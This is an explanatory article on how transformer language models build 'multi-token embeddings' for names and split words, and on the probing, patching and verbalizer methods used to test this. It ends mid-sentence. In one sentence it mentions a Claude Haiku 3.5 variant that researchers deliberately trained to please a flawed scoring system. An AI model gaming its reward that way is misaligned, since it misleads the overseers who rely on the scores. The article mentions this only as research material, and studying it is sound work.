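# Multi-token embeddings: how transformer language models represent names and words that span several tokens, and the facts attached to them

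## What is a multi-token embedding, and why would a language model need one?

A multi-token embedding is a vector inside a transformer language model that stands for a name or word spanning several tokens. A weighted sum of its coordinates is enough to recover a fact about the person, place or thing named, such as the sport an athlete plays. *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term in a study of how Pythia 2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, recalls which sport an athlete plays. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside trained networks, published the work as a series of posts. The multi-token embedding hypothesis is the claim that language models form such vectors in their early layers. It remains unproven, and the evidence is stronger for some parts than for others.

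A language model needs such a vector because its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For models of Pythia's generation, that vocabulary has about 50,000 entries. "Michael Jordan" becomes two tokens, "Michael" and " Jordan", the second including the space before it. To continue "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", the model needs a fact that belongs to neither token alone, since many people are named Michael and many have the surname Jordan. Nanda and colleagues give the example of Adam Smith, who shares a first name with Adam Driver and a surname with Will Smith but has little else in common with either.

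Ordinary words raise the same difficulty. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) point out in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that Pythia's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, has a single token for "Harvard" after a space but produces "Har" and "vard" when the space is missing. "Social security" is two tokens whose joint meaning has little to do with either. A bigger vocabulary would help only in part, because multi-word concepts such as "New York City" would still span several tokens even if the tokenizer had a token for every possible word, as the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, notes in its slides (2026).

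### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer first turns each token into a list of numbers by looking up the token's row in a token-embedding table. This table is a matrix with one row for each vocabulary entry and one column for each dimension of the model (12,288 in GPT-3). The row for " Jordan" is the same whether the text is about a basketball player or a river.

That row is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector that the model keeps at every token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer contains an attention part and an MLP part, and both read the stream and add something to it. At position $t$ and layer $\ell$,

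$$r_t^{(\ell)} = r_t^{(\ell-1)} + a_t^{(\ell)} + m_t^{(\ell)}$$

where $a$ is the output of attention, $m$ is the output of the MLP, and $r_t^{(0)}$ is the row from the table. (Some models, GPT-2 among them, also add a vector for the token's position at the start.) Because layers only add, information stays in the stream until some later layer writes its negative and cancels it.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and each head reads from the stream at one token and writes to the stream at another. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, write out the computation for GPT-2. Leaving aside a constant term, it is

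$$a_i = \sum_{h} \sum_{j=1}^{i} \alpha_{i,j,h}\, W_h^{O}\, v_h(x_j)$$

Here $v_h(x_j)$ is what head $h$ reads at position $j$, and the weights $\alpha_{i,j,h}$, which sum to one over $j$, set how much the head takes from each position. The matrix $W_h^{O}$ determines the directions in which the result is added to the residual stream.

The MLP layer works on one position at a time. Gurnee and colleagues give its output as

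$$m_t = W_{\text{proj}}\,\sigma\big(W_{\text{fc}}\,\gamma(r_t) + b_{\text{fc}}\big) + b_{\text{proj}}$$

with $\gamma$ a rescaling step and $\sigma$ a curve that lets large positive inputs through and flattens negative ones. The coordinates that come out of $\sigma$ are the neurons.

The bend in that curve matters for names. Suppose the vector at the surname were just the sum of one contribution from the first name and one from the surname. Any weighted sum of its coordinates would then score a full name as a first-name part plus a surname part. If a score above some threshold means "is an actor", Adam Driver and Will Smith must both score above it. But their scores have the same total as those of Adam Smith and "Will Driver", because both totals contain the same four parts. At least one of the economist and the unknown Mr Driver would therefore be classed as an actor too. Attention is not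 quite this additive, since its weights also depend on the tokens, but the non-linear neurons are the obvious place for a model to detect that two particular tokens occur together. Nanda and colleagues describe the operation as a Boolean AND on the raw tokens.

On the usual account, the layers write directions in the space of the residual stream, and each direction corresponds to a property such as "plays basketball". If a property has direction $w$, its strength in a vector $r$ is the weighted sum $w \cdot r = \sum_k w_k r_k$. A property is linearly readable if such a sum recovers it. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, compares each direction to a slider that attention heads and MLPs push up or down as a token passes through the model.

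### Why the last token

The inner sum in the attention formula stops at $j = i$, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Interpretability researchers call this causal attention. Because of it, the vector at "Michael" contains nothing about " Jordan", however many layers the model has. The position of " Jordan" is the first where the whole name is available.

Feucht and colleagues (2024) give the same explanation in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* for why earlier studies kept finding knowledge about an entity at the last token of its name. A model cannot add Seattle to the vector at "Space" before it has read "Needle", because the name could still turn out to be "Space Jam" or "Space Station".

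This argument establishes only the earliest position where a model could combine the tokens. The model could also keep "Michael" and " Jordan" separate until the word "of", where it has to predict the answer. Combining them at the last token of the name would let every later position use the result. Experiments are needed to show whether models do this.

Beckmann draws an idealised version of the whole process for the text "Michael Jordan plays", adapted from the Google DeepMind study. An attention head copies a "Michael" feature to the position of " Jordan". MLP layers there combine it with the "Jordan" feature into a single "Michael Jordan" feature, which brings in stored associations such as "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player". A later attention head carries these to the position of "plays", where the model predicts the next word. The drawing gives each feature its own neuron,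 which real models mostly don't do.

### What the hypothesis claims

Nanda and colleagues write that "an important role of early MLPs is to act as a 'multi-token embedding'". In their account, the MLPs select the right unit from the most recent few tokens and convert it into a useful representation, from which linear projections can recover the unit's attributes. The term describes the MLPs' role in that sentence, but elsewhere in the same post it means the vector they leave in the residual stream. The second sense is more convenient because later layers use the vector and researchers can measure it.

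Units vary in length, so the model can't always combine the same number of tokens. After "On Friday, the athlete Michael Jordan" the right unit is the last two tokens, and after "On her coronation, Queen Elizabeth II" it is the last three. Some mechanism in the early layers has to determine where the name starts, and the hypothesis is that early attention gathers the name's tokens.

The vector reportedly forms in roughly the first 10–20% of a model's layers, which rules out a name acquiring its facts gradually across all the layers. This also leaves few layers in which to combine the tokens. In Pythia, the attention and MLP parts of a layer read the residual stream in parallel, so, as Gurnee and colleagues note, the first layer's MLP receives information about only the current token. The second layer's MLP is the first that can respond to a pair of tokens.

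Linear readability is the most specific claim, and it makes the vector useful to later layers, which read the stream through linear maps. The claim would be false if only a nonlinear decoder could extract the sport from the vector. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) reports that the representations of different entities are almost linearly separable in early layers, even after the researchers reduced the vectors to 20 dimensions. This supports the general picture of linear directions more than the hypothesis itself, because separating mentions of different entities is less demanding than reading an entity's occupation from its vector.

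Nanda and colleagues also make a recommendation they describe as more speculative. They suggest that researchers treat the early layers as a black box that produces these vectors, much as they already treat the token-embedding table, and study what the vectors represent and how later layers use them. The claims about selection, depth and linearity could all hold even if this turned out to be bad advice.

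### Three things it resembles

The word "embedding" comes from a comparison with the token-embedding table, which stores one row per token. The comparison is imperfect because models don't store a row for every combination of tokens. Pairs alone would need 50,000 × 50,000 rows, or 2.5 billion, and names often run to three or four tokens. The model instead has to compute the vector each time from the tokens in its input. The comparison works only because Nanda and colleagues restrict it to the names of known entities, a far smaller set than all possible strings. Elhage and colleagues had earlier avoided the word "embedding" for vectors in the residual stream, partly because the stream at one token often devotes some of its space to other tokens. A multi-token embedding does this by definition, since the vector at " Jordan" describes more than that one token.

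Contextual word embeddings, familiar since the 2018 language model BERT, capture how a word's vector changes with its surroundings, so "bank" gets one vector in a sentence about a river and another in a sentence about loans. A multi-token embedding is defined as a representation of a unit, such as a full name, that doesn't depend on any further context. The model must combine the tokens "Michael" and " Jordan" before it can represent the man, whatever the rest of the sentence is about.

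Averaging the vectors of a phrase's tokens, the simplest way to get a vector for the phrase, loses word order, so "black hole" and "hole black" get the same vector (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*). To measure how much averaging loses, Gong and colleagues took 500 words that are normally single tokens from the vocabularies of five models and split each in two, as in "air" and "port". They then found which of 500 reference directions, each associated with the model producing one of the intact words, was closest to a vector built from the fragments. The mean of the two fragments identified the right word in 23.4% to 66.8% of cases, depending on the model. Vectors derived by running the model on the split word identified it in 98.0% to 99.8%. They read those vectors from a neutral sentence placed after the word, so the test shows that the layers compute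 something an average lacks, but not that it is present at the word's last token.

Averaged token embeddings also represent facts poorly. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023) examines names such as that of the sprinter Pietro Mennea, which splits into four tokens. For each vector, it takes the 50 highest-ranked vocabulary tokens and computes an "attributes rate", which rises with the number of those tokens that relate to the person. The mean of a name's token embeddings scored 4.1 in GPT-2 and 11.5 in GPT-J, a larger open model. The best single token in each name scored 19.3 and 28.6 on average, so taking the mean had diluted the little information the embeddings held about the person. Vectors in later layers scored considerably higher than either.

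Those figures also show that token embeddings can carry some information on their own. Some surnames are rare or famous enough for a fact to attach to a single row of the table. Nanda and colleagues found that a simple classifier could guess an athlete's sport from token embeddings alone more accurately than chance, and that accuracy rose smoothly through the layers that matter for the lookup. The early layers therefore add to a weak signal already in the embeddings of some names, and supply nearly all of the signal for others.

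### The limits its authors set

Nanda and colleagues say that they extrapolated from detailed evidence on 1,500 athletes, three sports and one model, and they describe the wider claim as broadly supported by the earlier literature. They expect it to hold where a model recognises an entity in the text and recalls an attribute of it. They make no such prediction for questions that chain several facts together, or for knowledge with a richer structure than which athlete plays which sport.

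They also doubt that real models separate the unit from its context as sharply as the definition does. Models probably build contextual multi-token embeddings, in which the surrounding text adds information to the name's vector. This weakens the contrast with BERT-style embeddings, since the difference may lie only in what the early layers contribute before context is added at the same position. They keep the concept because something in the model has to represent the name as a unit, and no single token accounts for that representation.

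### Detokenization, the older idea

Researchers had observed that early layers reassemble words before the hypothesis was proposed. Kamoda and colleagues trace the word "de-tokenization" to a 2022 paper by Elhage and others, who had trained a language model and used the word to describe how its first layers map multi-token and compound words to a representation of their meaning. One of their examples was a neuron that responded to "Libertarian", which the tokenizer had split into "Libert" and "arian". According to Feucht and colleagues, Elhage and others also found early neurons that fired on the last tokens of famous people's names, which is close to the Michael Jordan example.

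Gurnee and colleagues then looked for detokenization in Pythia models. They searched for neurons that respond to one of 21 compound words, such as "prime factors", but not to either word paired with a different one. They found many that separated the cases almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons also fired for unrelated phrases. For example, one that responded to "prime factors" also responded to "International Coven". The summed activations of three such neurons still isolated "social security" from every other token combination they observed. Gurnee and colleagues took this as a sign that early layers build a very large "pseudo-vocabulary" of words and phrases through superposition, in which many entries share the same neurons. Their evidence was mostly correlational, and they warn that probing provides little evidence about cause.

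Detokenization requires the model to represent "Michael" and " Jordan" as a unit. The multi-token embedding hypothesis adds that the unit's vector also contains known facts about the man, each along its own direction. Evidence for the older idea, detokenization, has since grown a good deal. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) finds that attention followed by an MLP reassembles split English words in twelve models, within the first 6–30% of layers. But the study used only words that the tokenizer can also represent as a single token, and it measured success by how closely the split word's vector matches the intact word's vector. A full name such as "Michael Jordan" has no single-token version to compare with, so testing the hypothesis requires looking for the facts in the vector itself.

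## How can researchers tell what a residual-stream vector contains?

The simplest way to look for a fact in a vector is to train a linear probe, a small classifier that receives the vector and tries to predict the fact. To test for an athlete's sport, a researcher runs the model on many athletes' names, saves the residual-stream vector at the last token of each name and fits a logistic regression to these vectors. For a vector $r$, the probe gives sport $k$ the probability

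$$p(k \mid r) = \frac{e^{\,w_k \cdot r + b_k}}{\sum_j e^{\,w_j \cdot r + b_j}}$$

The probe has a list of weights $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$ for each sport $k$. Training adjusts them to raise the probability of the correct sport across the training names, usually with a penalty on large weights. The probe predicts the sport with the highest score $w_k \cdot r + b_k$. This score is a weighted sum of the coordinates of $r$ plus a constant, so a probe that works on names left out of training is evidence that the sport is linearly readable.

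### A probe on 1,500 athletes

The athletes in the Google DeepMind study played baseball, basketball or American football, and the vectors in Pythia 2.8B have 2,560 dimensions. If a researcher trains a probe on 80% of the 1,500 names and tests it on the rest, the probe has 1,200 training names and 3 × 2,560 = 7,680 weights.

A probe of that size could reach 100% accuracy on the training names even if their sports were assigned at random. The training vectors form a matrix $X$ with 1,200 rows and 2,560 columns. Unless some of the vectors are linear combinations of others, the equation $Xw = y$ has a solution for every list of 1,200 target scores $y$. Only the probe's accuracy on the 300 held-out names is therefore evidence about what the vectors contain.

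With 300 names, luck still plays a part. An accuracy of 90% has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{300}} \approx 0.017$$

or about 1.7 percentage points, so the true figure probably lies between 87% and 93%. A gap of two points between neighbouring layers could easily be noise. Google DeepMind trained its probes on ten different random splits at each layer for this reason. Repeating the split shows how much the result depends on which names land in the test set, but it doesn't add any names.

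### What to compare the accuracy with

The lowest baseline is the majority-class rate, the score of a classifier that always gives the most common answer. It is 33% if the three sports are equally common, but 60% if 900 of the 1,500 athletes play baseball.

Researchers can compare a probe's accuracy with that of a probe on the raw tokens, which is a higher baseline than chance. For two-token names, Google DeepMind measured 50% accuracy on the summed token representations, compared with 33% for guessing. If a probe on a later layer scores 90%, the layers in between account for about 40 points of that, and the tokens account for the 17 points between chance and 50%.

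Shared tokens can also inflate a probe's test score when names containing the same token appear in both the training and test sets. Peyton Manning and Eli Manning both played American football. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a probe can get the second right by learning that " Manning" goes with football. Keeping all athletes with the same surname in the same set prevents this. Doing the same for first names is rarely possible, since names like Michael and Chris would link most of the athletes into one group. Google DeepMind split its data at random, so shared surnames may have raised its scores a little, though they would have raised the score on the raw tokens too.

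A more general check is to train the same kind of probe on random labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, called this a control task, and they called the gap between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the true labels} - \text{accuracy on the control labels}$$

When selectivity is low, researchers can't tell whether a probe relied on the property being tested or on spurious features, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research. Hewitt and Liang found that, for labelling parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy. This is one reason to prefer linear probes even when a more powerful classifier would be slightly more accurate.

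Their control tasks give each word a random label that it keeps wherever it occurs, so a probe can do well by memorising words. But in the athlete experiment each name occurs only once, and no probe can predict the random label of a name it hasn't seen. Control accuracy on the test names should therefore stay near one in three, however badly the probe overfits. A higher figure would point to a mistake, such as the same athlete appearing on both sides of the split. The control is more informative when a study uses each athlete in many sentences. If the researcher splits those sentences at random, a probe could identify the athlete and reproduce the label it learned in training, whether or not the vector contains the sport.

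In a clean result, probes score much higher than control probes. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes on a task about odd and even counts scored at least 99.97%, while control probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Critics have questioned what a control task measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but must always have one label in a control task, so the best strategy for the control task is to memorise the labels. Accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task therefore come from rather different problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially when the probes read a model with random weights. The choice of model should have made little difference if control accuracy measured only the power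 of the probe.

Researchers can also shuffle the labels while leaving a known shortcut intact. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict from a model's internal state whether it will succeed at a task. Such a probe could do well just by learning that success is more common for states at some positions in the text than at others. Shuffling the success labels only among states at the same position preserves that pattern, and all 50 probes still outperformed their controls. For athletes, the equivalent would be to shuffle sports only among people with the same surname.

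The choice of names can also make a probe look better than it is. Google DeepMind gives the example of a model that knows nothing about 1,000 athletes and guesses a sport for each. About 333 lucky guesses could then enter the dataset as knowledge. To reduce this, Google DeepMind kept only athletes for whom Pythia gave the correct sport more than 50% probability, since a model that is guessing seldom puts that much probability on one word.

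### From readable to used

A probe that passes all these checks still shows only that the vector is correlated with the sport. The sport might be readable along a direction that no later layer uses, or the probe might have found something else that correlates with the sport, such as the era in which an athlete played. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) discusses several studies since 2021 on whether a model uses what a probe can read. To find out, researchers have to change the vector and see whether the model's output changes.

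Ablation removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation, the crudest version, sets the output of a neuron, head or layer to zero, which may put the model in a state that never occurs in practice. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over many prompts, and resample ablation substitutes its output from another random prompt. The choice of method can greatly affect the result. When Google DeepMind ablated one neuron in Pythia, the model's loss on baseball players (its average penalty for giving the right answer too little probability) rose from 0.167 to 0.284 with mean ablation and to 0.559 with zero ablation.

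The measured effect of removing a component also depends on the metric. Accuracy changes only when the correct sport is no longer the model's top prediction. If several components support the same answer, removing one may leave accuracy unchanged while the loss clearly increases. Other components may also compensate for the missing one, so a small effect is weak evidence that the component did nothing.

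To remove a single fact, a researcher can ablate one direction $w$ by subtracting the part of the vector that lies along it:

$$r' = r - \frac{w \cdot r}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

If ablating the direction makes the model's answers worse, and ablating a random direction does less harm, later layers were probably using the original direction. If the answers don't get worse, the model may still depend on the fact, because the vector may also hold it along a second direction. *Refit the Probe* states this limit in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". Researchers can train a new probe on the ablated vectors to see whether the fact can still be read from them.

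Activation patching replaces a vector instead of damaging it. A researcher runs the model on a prompt about Tim Duncan, who played basketball, and replaces a vector with one saved from a prompt about the baseball player George Brett. Researchers usually measure the change in the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "basketball" minus its score for "baseball". Path patching is more selective and changes the vector only in the input to one later component.

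Patching the whole vector at the last token of the name shows that something there matters to the answer. It can't show that the sport does, because everything else about Duncan changes as well. The researcher can narrow the test by patching only within the probe's subspace. The probabilities of a three-sport probe depend only on the differences between its weight vectors, so everything it reads lies in two dimensions. If $P$ projects onto those two dimensions, the patched vector is

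$$r' = r_{\text{Duncan}} + P\,(r_{\text{Brett}} - r_{\text{Duncan}})$$

The probe now gives exactly the probabilities it gave for Brett, and the other 2,558 dimensions still have the values they had for Duncan. If the model switches to baseball, later layers are sensitive to the directions the probe found.

Patching a subspace can change the model's answer through a pathway the model doesn't ordinarily use, a problem Google DeepMind credits Makelov and others with identifying. It can happen when the subspace mixes two directions: one that tracks the sport but has no effect on the output, and one that affects the output but normally never varies with the sport. Patching then makes the second direction vary with the first. Google DeepMind considers this mostly a danger when researchers search for a subspace by how strongly it affects the output. A probe learns from correlation alone, so it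 is unlikely to include a direction that never varies with the sport.

The DeepMind team also doubts that it always matters whether the model uses the information. A model that turns the tokens of a name into a linear representation of a sport has done something worth explaining, even if a parallel mechanism produces most of the final answer. If researchers could read the sport from the vector but the model didn't use it, that would support the multi-token embedding hypothesis's claim about what the vector contains and undermine its claim that later layers rely on it.

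### Probes built from the model's own weights

A researcher can also take a probe from the model without training one. An attention head applies a fixed linear map $M$ to whatever it reads, leaving aside a rescaling step. The model then scores each vocabulary word by comparing the residual stream with a vector for that word. If $u_k$ is the vector for sport $k$, the head's direct contribution to that sport's score is

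$$u_k \cdot M r = (M^{\top} u_k) \cdot r$$

which is again a weighted sum of the coordinates of $r$, with weights $w_k = M^{\top} u_k$. Google DeepMind built its main probe this way from L16H20, an attribute-extracting head in Pythia, and set the constants by subtracting the average vector.

Such a probe is harder to overfit because its weights aren't fitted to labels. It needs no training set, so all 1,500 athletes can serve as test cases, and the standard error on an accuracy of 90% falls from 1.7 to about 0.8 percentage points. Unlike a trained probe, it also shows that the model has a component that reads the sport along those directions and passes it towards the output.

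Choosing the head brings back a little of the problem. Pythia 2.8B has 1,024 heads, and a researcher could turn each into a probe and keep the best. Google DeepMind warns that this search risks overfitting more than first finding the few heads that affect the answer. The risk is modest with 1,500 athletes, because if all 1,024 probes gave random answers, the best would score only about 37%. A greater limitation is that the method finds only facts that some known head carries to the output, whereas researchers can train a probe to look for anything they can label. The DeepMind team used trained probes for much of the project because they were quicker, and described them as an underrated tool.

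### Methods that answer in words

A probe can test only for answers that a researcher has listed in advance. Several methods avoid this limit by turning the vector into words. The oldest is the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to an intermediate vector and lists the vocabulary words that score highest. It is much less accurate in early layers, where a multi-token embedding should form.

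Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, treat the logit lens as a special case of a broader procedure. They take a vector from one prompt, insert it into a second prompt at a chosen position and layer, and let the model continue from there. With $h_i^{\ell}$ for the vector at position $i$ and layer $\ell$ of the first prompt, the operation is

$$\bar h_{i^*}^{\,\ell^*} \leftarrow f\big(h_i^{\ell}\big)$$

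The starred position and layer belong to the second prompt, and $f$ is an optional conversion, needed when a different model reads the vector. The second prompt determines what information the researcher looks for. With the vector in place of X, "The capital of X is" tests whether a country's capital can be recovered from its vector, and "Tell me facts about X" elicits a description. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied the method to the last token of "Alexander the Great", vectors from successive layers produced descriptions of Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander.

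The method needs no training data. On twelve tasks of factual and commonsense knowledge, it was significantly more accurate than probes on six and did about as well on five others. But Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers after the insertion can add information the vector didn't contain. Using a fresh prompt only prevents those layers from drawing more information from the first prompt.

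Sparse autoencoders break a vector into parts. They approximate it as

$$r \approx b + \sum_i f_i(r)\, d_i$$

where the $d_i$ are thousands of learned directions and training pushes most of the strengths $f_i(r)$ to zero. A person or another model then names each direction by reading the texts that activate it most. No one has to choose the categories beforehand, but the autoencoder has to have learned a direction for the thing in question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, met this problem with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had secretly trained to please a flawed scoring system. The autoencoder, trained on general text, had directions for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the underlying aim. An autoencoder could similarly have a direction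 for Michael Jordan and none for a minor-league pitcher. And a direction that activates on "Michael Jordan" identifies the man without showing that his sport is separately readable.

Trained verbalizers are language models that learn to describe or answer questions about another model's vectors. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on about a million examples, which included questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no classification and predicting the text around a vector. They add each vector $v$ to the verbalizer's own residual stream $h$ at a placeholder token, scaled to match its length:

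$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The verbalizer then answers an ordinary question, such as "What is this person's favorite food?"

### When the decoder already knows the answer

If the vector at " Jordan" held only the name "Michael Jordan", a verbalizer that recovered the name could still answer "basketball", because it is a language model and learned who Michael Jordan is during its own training. Patchscopes has the same weakness. This is a serious confound for names, since the dispute is over whether the vector holds the facts or only the identity that a later computation could use to look them up. A linear probe has no such background knowledge, because it learns about athletes only from the names in its training set.

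Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about vectors from another copy of the model, then asked the same questions with the original text in place of the vectors.

| What the decoder received | Athlete's sport | Athlete's position | Average over six kinds of fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors from every token, read by a trained verbalizer | 84% | 66% | 64% |
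| One vector, read by Patchscopes | 73% | 41% | 38% |
| The text alone | 76% | 59% | 64% |

On average the vectors added nothing. A score of 84% on such a test therefore can't show that the sport was in the vector, though the verbalizer may still have used what the model had added to the vectors. A further problem with the Patchscopes figure is that the test inserted the vector at each layer of the decoder in turn and counted a success if any of the resulting answers was right. With one source layer and one insertion, accuracy on athletes' sports fell to 16%.

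Li and colleagues then separated the two sources of knowledge by training a model on biographies of invented people and giving its vectors to a verbalizer that had not been trained on those biographies. When people's names hinted at their countries, the verbalizer got the country right 72% of the time. After the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, accuracy fell to 3%, and the verbalizer's answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones the model had learned. In the reverse test, the verbalizer had been trained on a set of invented people and the model under inspection had not. The verbalizer still answered 12% to 45% of the questions correctly, depending on the kind of fact. Guessing explains part of this, because each question had at most ten possible answers, but even the list of possible answers came from the verbalizer's own training.

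Another possible explanation for the poor result on shuffled facts is that the vectors didn't contain the facts in a readable form. In a related experiment with invented people, a linear probe averaged only about 25% on people it hadn't seen, but this may be because it had just 160 different people to learn from.

Karvonen and colleagues replied with a version of the same test. They wrote 500 biographies and interviews for each of 100 invented people and trained models on them. Then they gave an activation oracle the vectors from a prompt that contained only the person's name. The oracle had been trained on the original model and never on the biographies, so it couldn't supply the facts itself. Its accuracy was about 14% on open models, compared with 5% for an untrained decoder, and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. Some facts stored only in a model's weights had therefore reached the vectors. The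 open models' knowledge of these facts was brittle, since they answered more than 80% of open-ended questions correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions. The experiment also gives little evidence about the last token, because the oracle received vectors from every token of the prompt, taken halfway through the model.

Later work has been less favourable to the released oracles. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that they scored at or near chance on three tasks designed so that recovering the nearby text would not help. On an arithmetic task, the oracle gave the same few numbers whatever the problem. The paper recommends that every evaluation include a run without the vector, which would measure how much the decoder can answer from its own knowledge.

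In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the training and found that some of the failures came from the scoring. On one yes-or-no task, the original oracle scored 50% because it nearly always answered no, although its confidence in that answer still separated the yes cases from the no cases well. They also reduced invented answers by asking each question ten times and keeping an answer only if it came up at least eight times. On a task of finding a secret word, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but kept only 19.4% of the items. Agreement doesn't remove the confound, because a decoder that recognises a famous name will give the same answer from its own knowledge every time.

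Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to ensure that descriptions reflect what a vector contains by training two copies of the model together. In these natural language autoencoders, one copy describes a vector in words and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. They measured the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the second copy does no better than always guessing the average vector and 1 if it rebuilds every vector exactly. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8, but the descriptions still contained many false details, such as naming a specific king when the text mentioned only his dynasty.

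This check is weaker for names because both copies have learned the same facts. The second copy could rebuild a "plays basketball" direction from the words "Michael Jordan" alone, so a good reconstruction doesn't show which facts in the description came from the vector and which the first copy added. Editing the description gives stronger evidence. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of a vector from a half-finished rhyme, and added the resulting change in the reconstructed vector to the model's residual stream, the model altered its rhyme about half the time. However, they trained these systems on middle-to-late layers, not early ones.

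## How do the pieces of a split word come together in one vector?

Researchers have mostly studied this process in ordinary words, because a model can receive the same word whole or split. Llama 2's tokenizer has a single token for "cats", but a researcher can bypass the tokenizer and supply "ca" and "ts" instead. The researcher can then compare the vector the model builds at "ts" against the one it builds for the whole word.

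### The whole word at the last token

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) made this comparison on Wikipedia text. They took single-token words longer than three characters, split each at random into two to five tokens, and gave Llama 2 7B the split word after the 100 tokens that preceded it in the text. At each layer, they checked which row of the token-embedding table was closest to the vector at the word's last token. At layer 15 of 32, the best layer, the closest row was the original word's more than 80% of the time. For 93.2% of the words, the original word's row was closest in at least one layer. The rate fell in later layers, possibly because the vector had begun to represent the next word instead.

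The same effect was weaker for misspelled words such as "develoment", which is split into "de", "vel" and "oment". For such words, the last token's vector matched the correctly spelled word about 40% of the time.

Words that the tokenizer always splits have no row of their own to match, so Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes, inserting the last token's vector into a prompt that told the model to repeat the word twice. Vectors from layers 5 to 7 produced the full word in 64% of cases, although the model had never received such a vector as input. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector worked. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model's "inner lexicon" may lack these words. But the readout could also be at fault, since a vector might capture a word's meaning without containing enough information to spell it in three tokens.

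They also tested whether models treat real words differently from strings that only look like words. They made 10,000 nonwords by shuffling the tokens of real words, keeping prefixes at the front and suffixes at the end. A classifier that compared each last-token vector with its four nearest neighbours separated words from nonwords with 89% accuracy at layer 13. At the second-to-last token, accuracy reached only 61%. The classifier sometimes mistook rare words such as "Unitarianism" for nonwords, and it mistook "nonwith" for a word.

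If these vectors stand for whole words, a model should be able to use them as vocabulary entries. Kaplan and colleagues added such entries to Llama 2 for words that it normally splits, adjusting them with a short training run that left the rest of the model unchanged. The model then predicted the next token of Wikipedia text with 51.9% accuracy, compared with 52.2% before the entries were added and 47.3% with entries made by averaging the token embeddings.

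### Attention gathers, then the MLPs write

Kaplan and colleagues measured attention in 5,571 two-token words to see how the vector forms. In layers 1 and 2, a word's last token attended to its first token more strongly than a single-token word attended to the word before it. In layers 3 to 17, it attended less strongly than the single-token word did. The model seems to collect information from the first token in the early layers and make little use of that token afterwards.

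A high attention weight doesn't show that the model needs the information it receives. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, tested whether it does by blocking attention. They gave three newer models questions spelled out one character at a time, and measured the share of the usual tokens that appeared among the top five matches for at least one vector in a layer. At the best layer, this share was between 51% and 97%, depending on the model and the set of questions. It fell in all three models when the researchers stopped the characters of a token from attending to one another in the first five layers. Their mask, as defined, also stops each character from attending to itself, so it may disrupt the model in unrelated ways.

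Across models, the share of words recovered is a poor guide to how well they handle such text. On a set of school science questions, Qwen2.5 7B recovered 54% of the tokens and lost 2.3 percentage points of accuracy when the words were spelled out, while Llama 3.2 3B recovered 70% and lost 35.8 points. When a model recovers the words seems to matter more. Llama 3.2 recovered only about a quarter of them in its early layers, but subtracting the recovered words' directions starting in those layers did much more harm than subtracting them only in later layers, where most of the recovery took place.

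Kaplan and colleagues compared each MLP layer's output alone with the token-embedding table. For 70% of their misspelled words, at least one layer's MLP output matched the intended word, typically a few layers before the residual stream did. They then deleted the matching outputs by setting them to zero. For words such as "eating", split into "eat" and "ing", these were about 5% of the MLP outputs. Deleting them reduced the share of words that could be read from the residual stream from 85% to 18%, while deleting the same number of random outputs had little effect.

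Some of that drop is unavoidable, because removing a vector that resembles "eating" makes what is left resemble "eating" less. Testing the model's answers avoids this problem. With country names split in two, Llama 2 completed "The capital of [country] is" correctly 88% of the time. Deleting random MLP outputs reduced this to 74%, and deleting those that matched the country's name reduced it to 41%. The model therefore uses these matching outputs, at least when recalling a capital.

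### Swapping one component at a time

Busigin and Pinter separated the two steps more cleanly with activation patching, working first with Llama 2 7B. They score a split word by its canonicity, which is the cosine similarity between its last-token vector and the vector of the intact word, both taken from the second-to-last layer:

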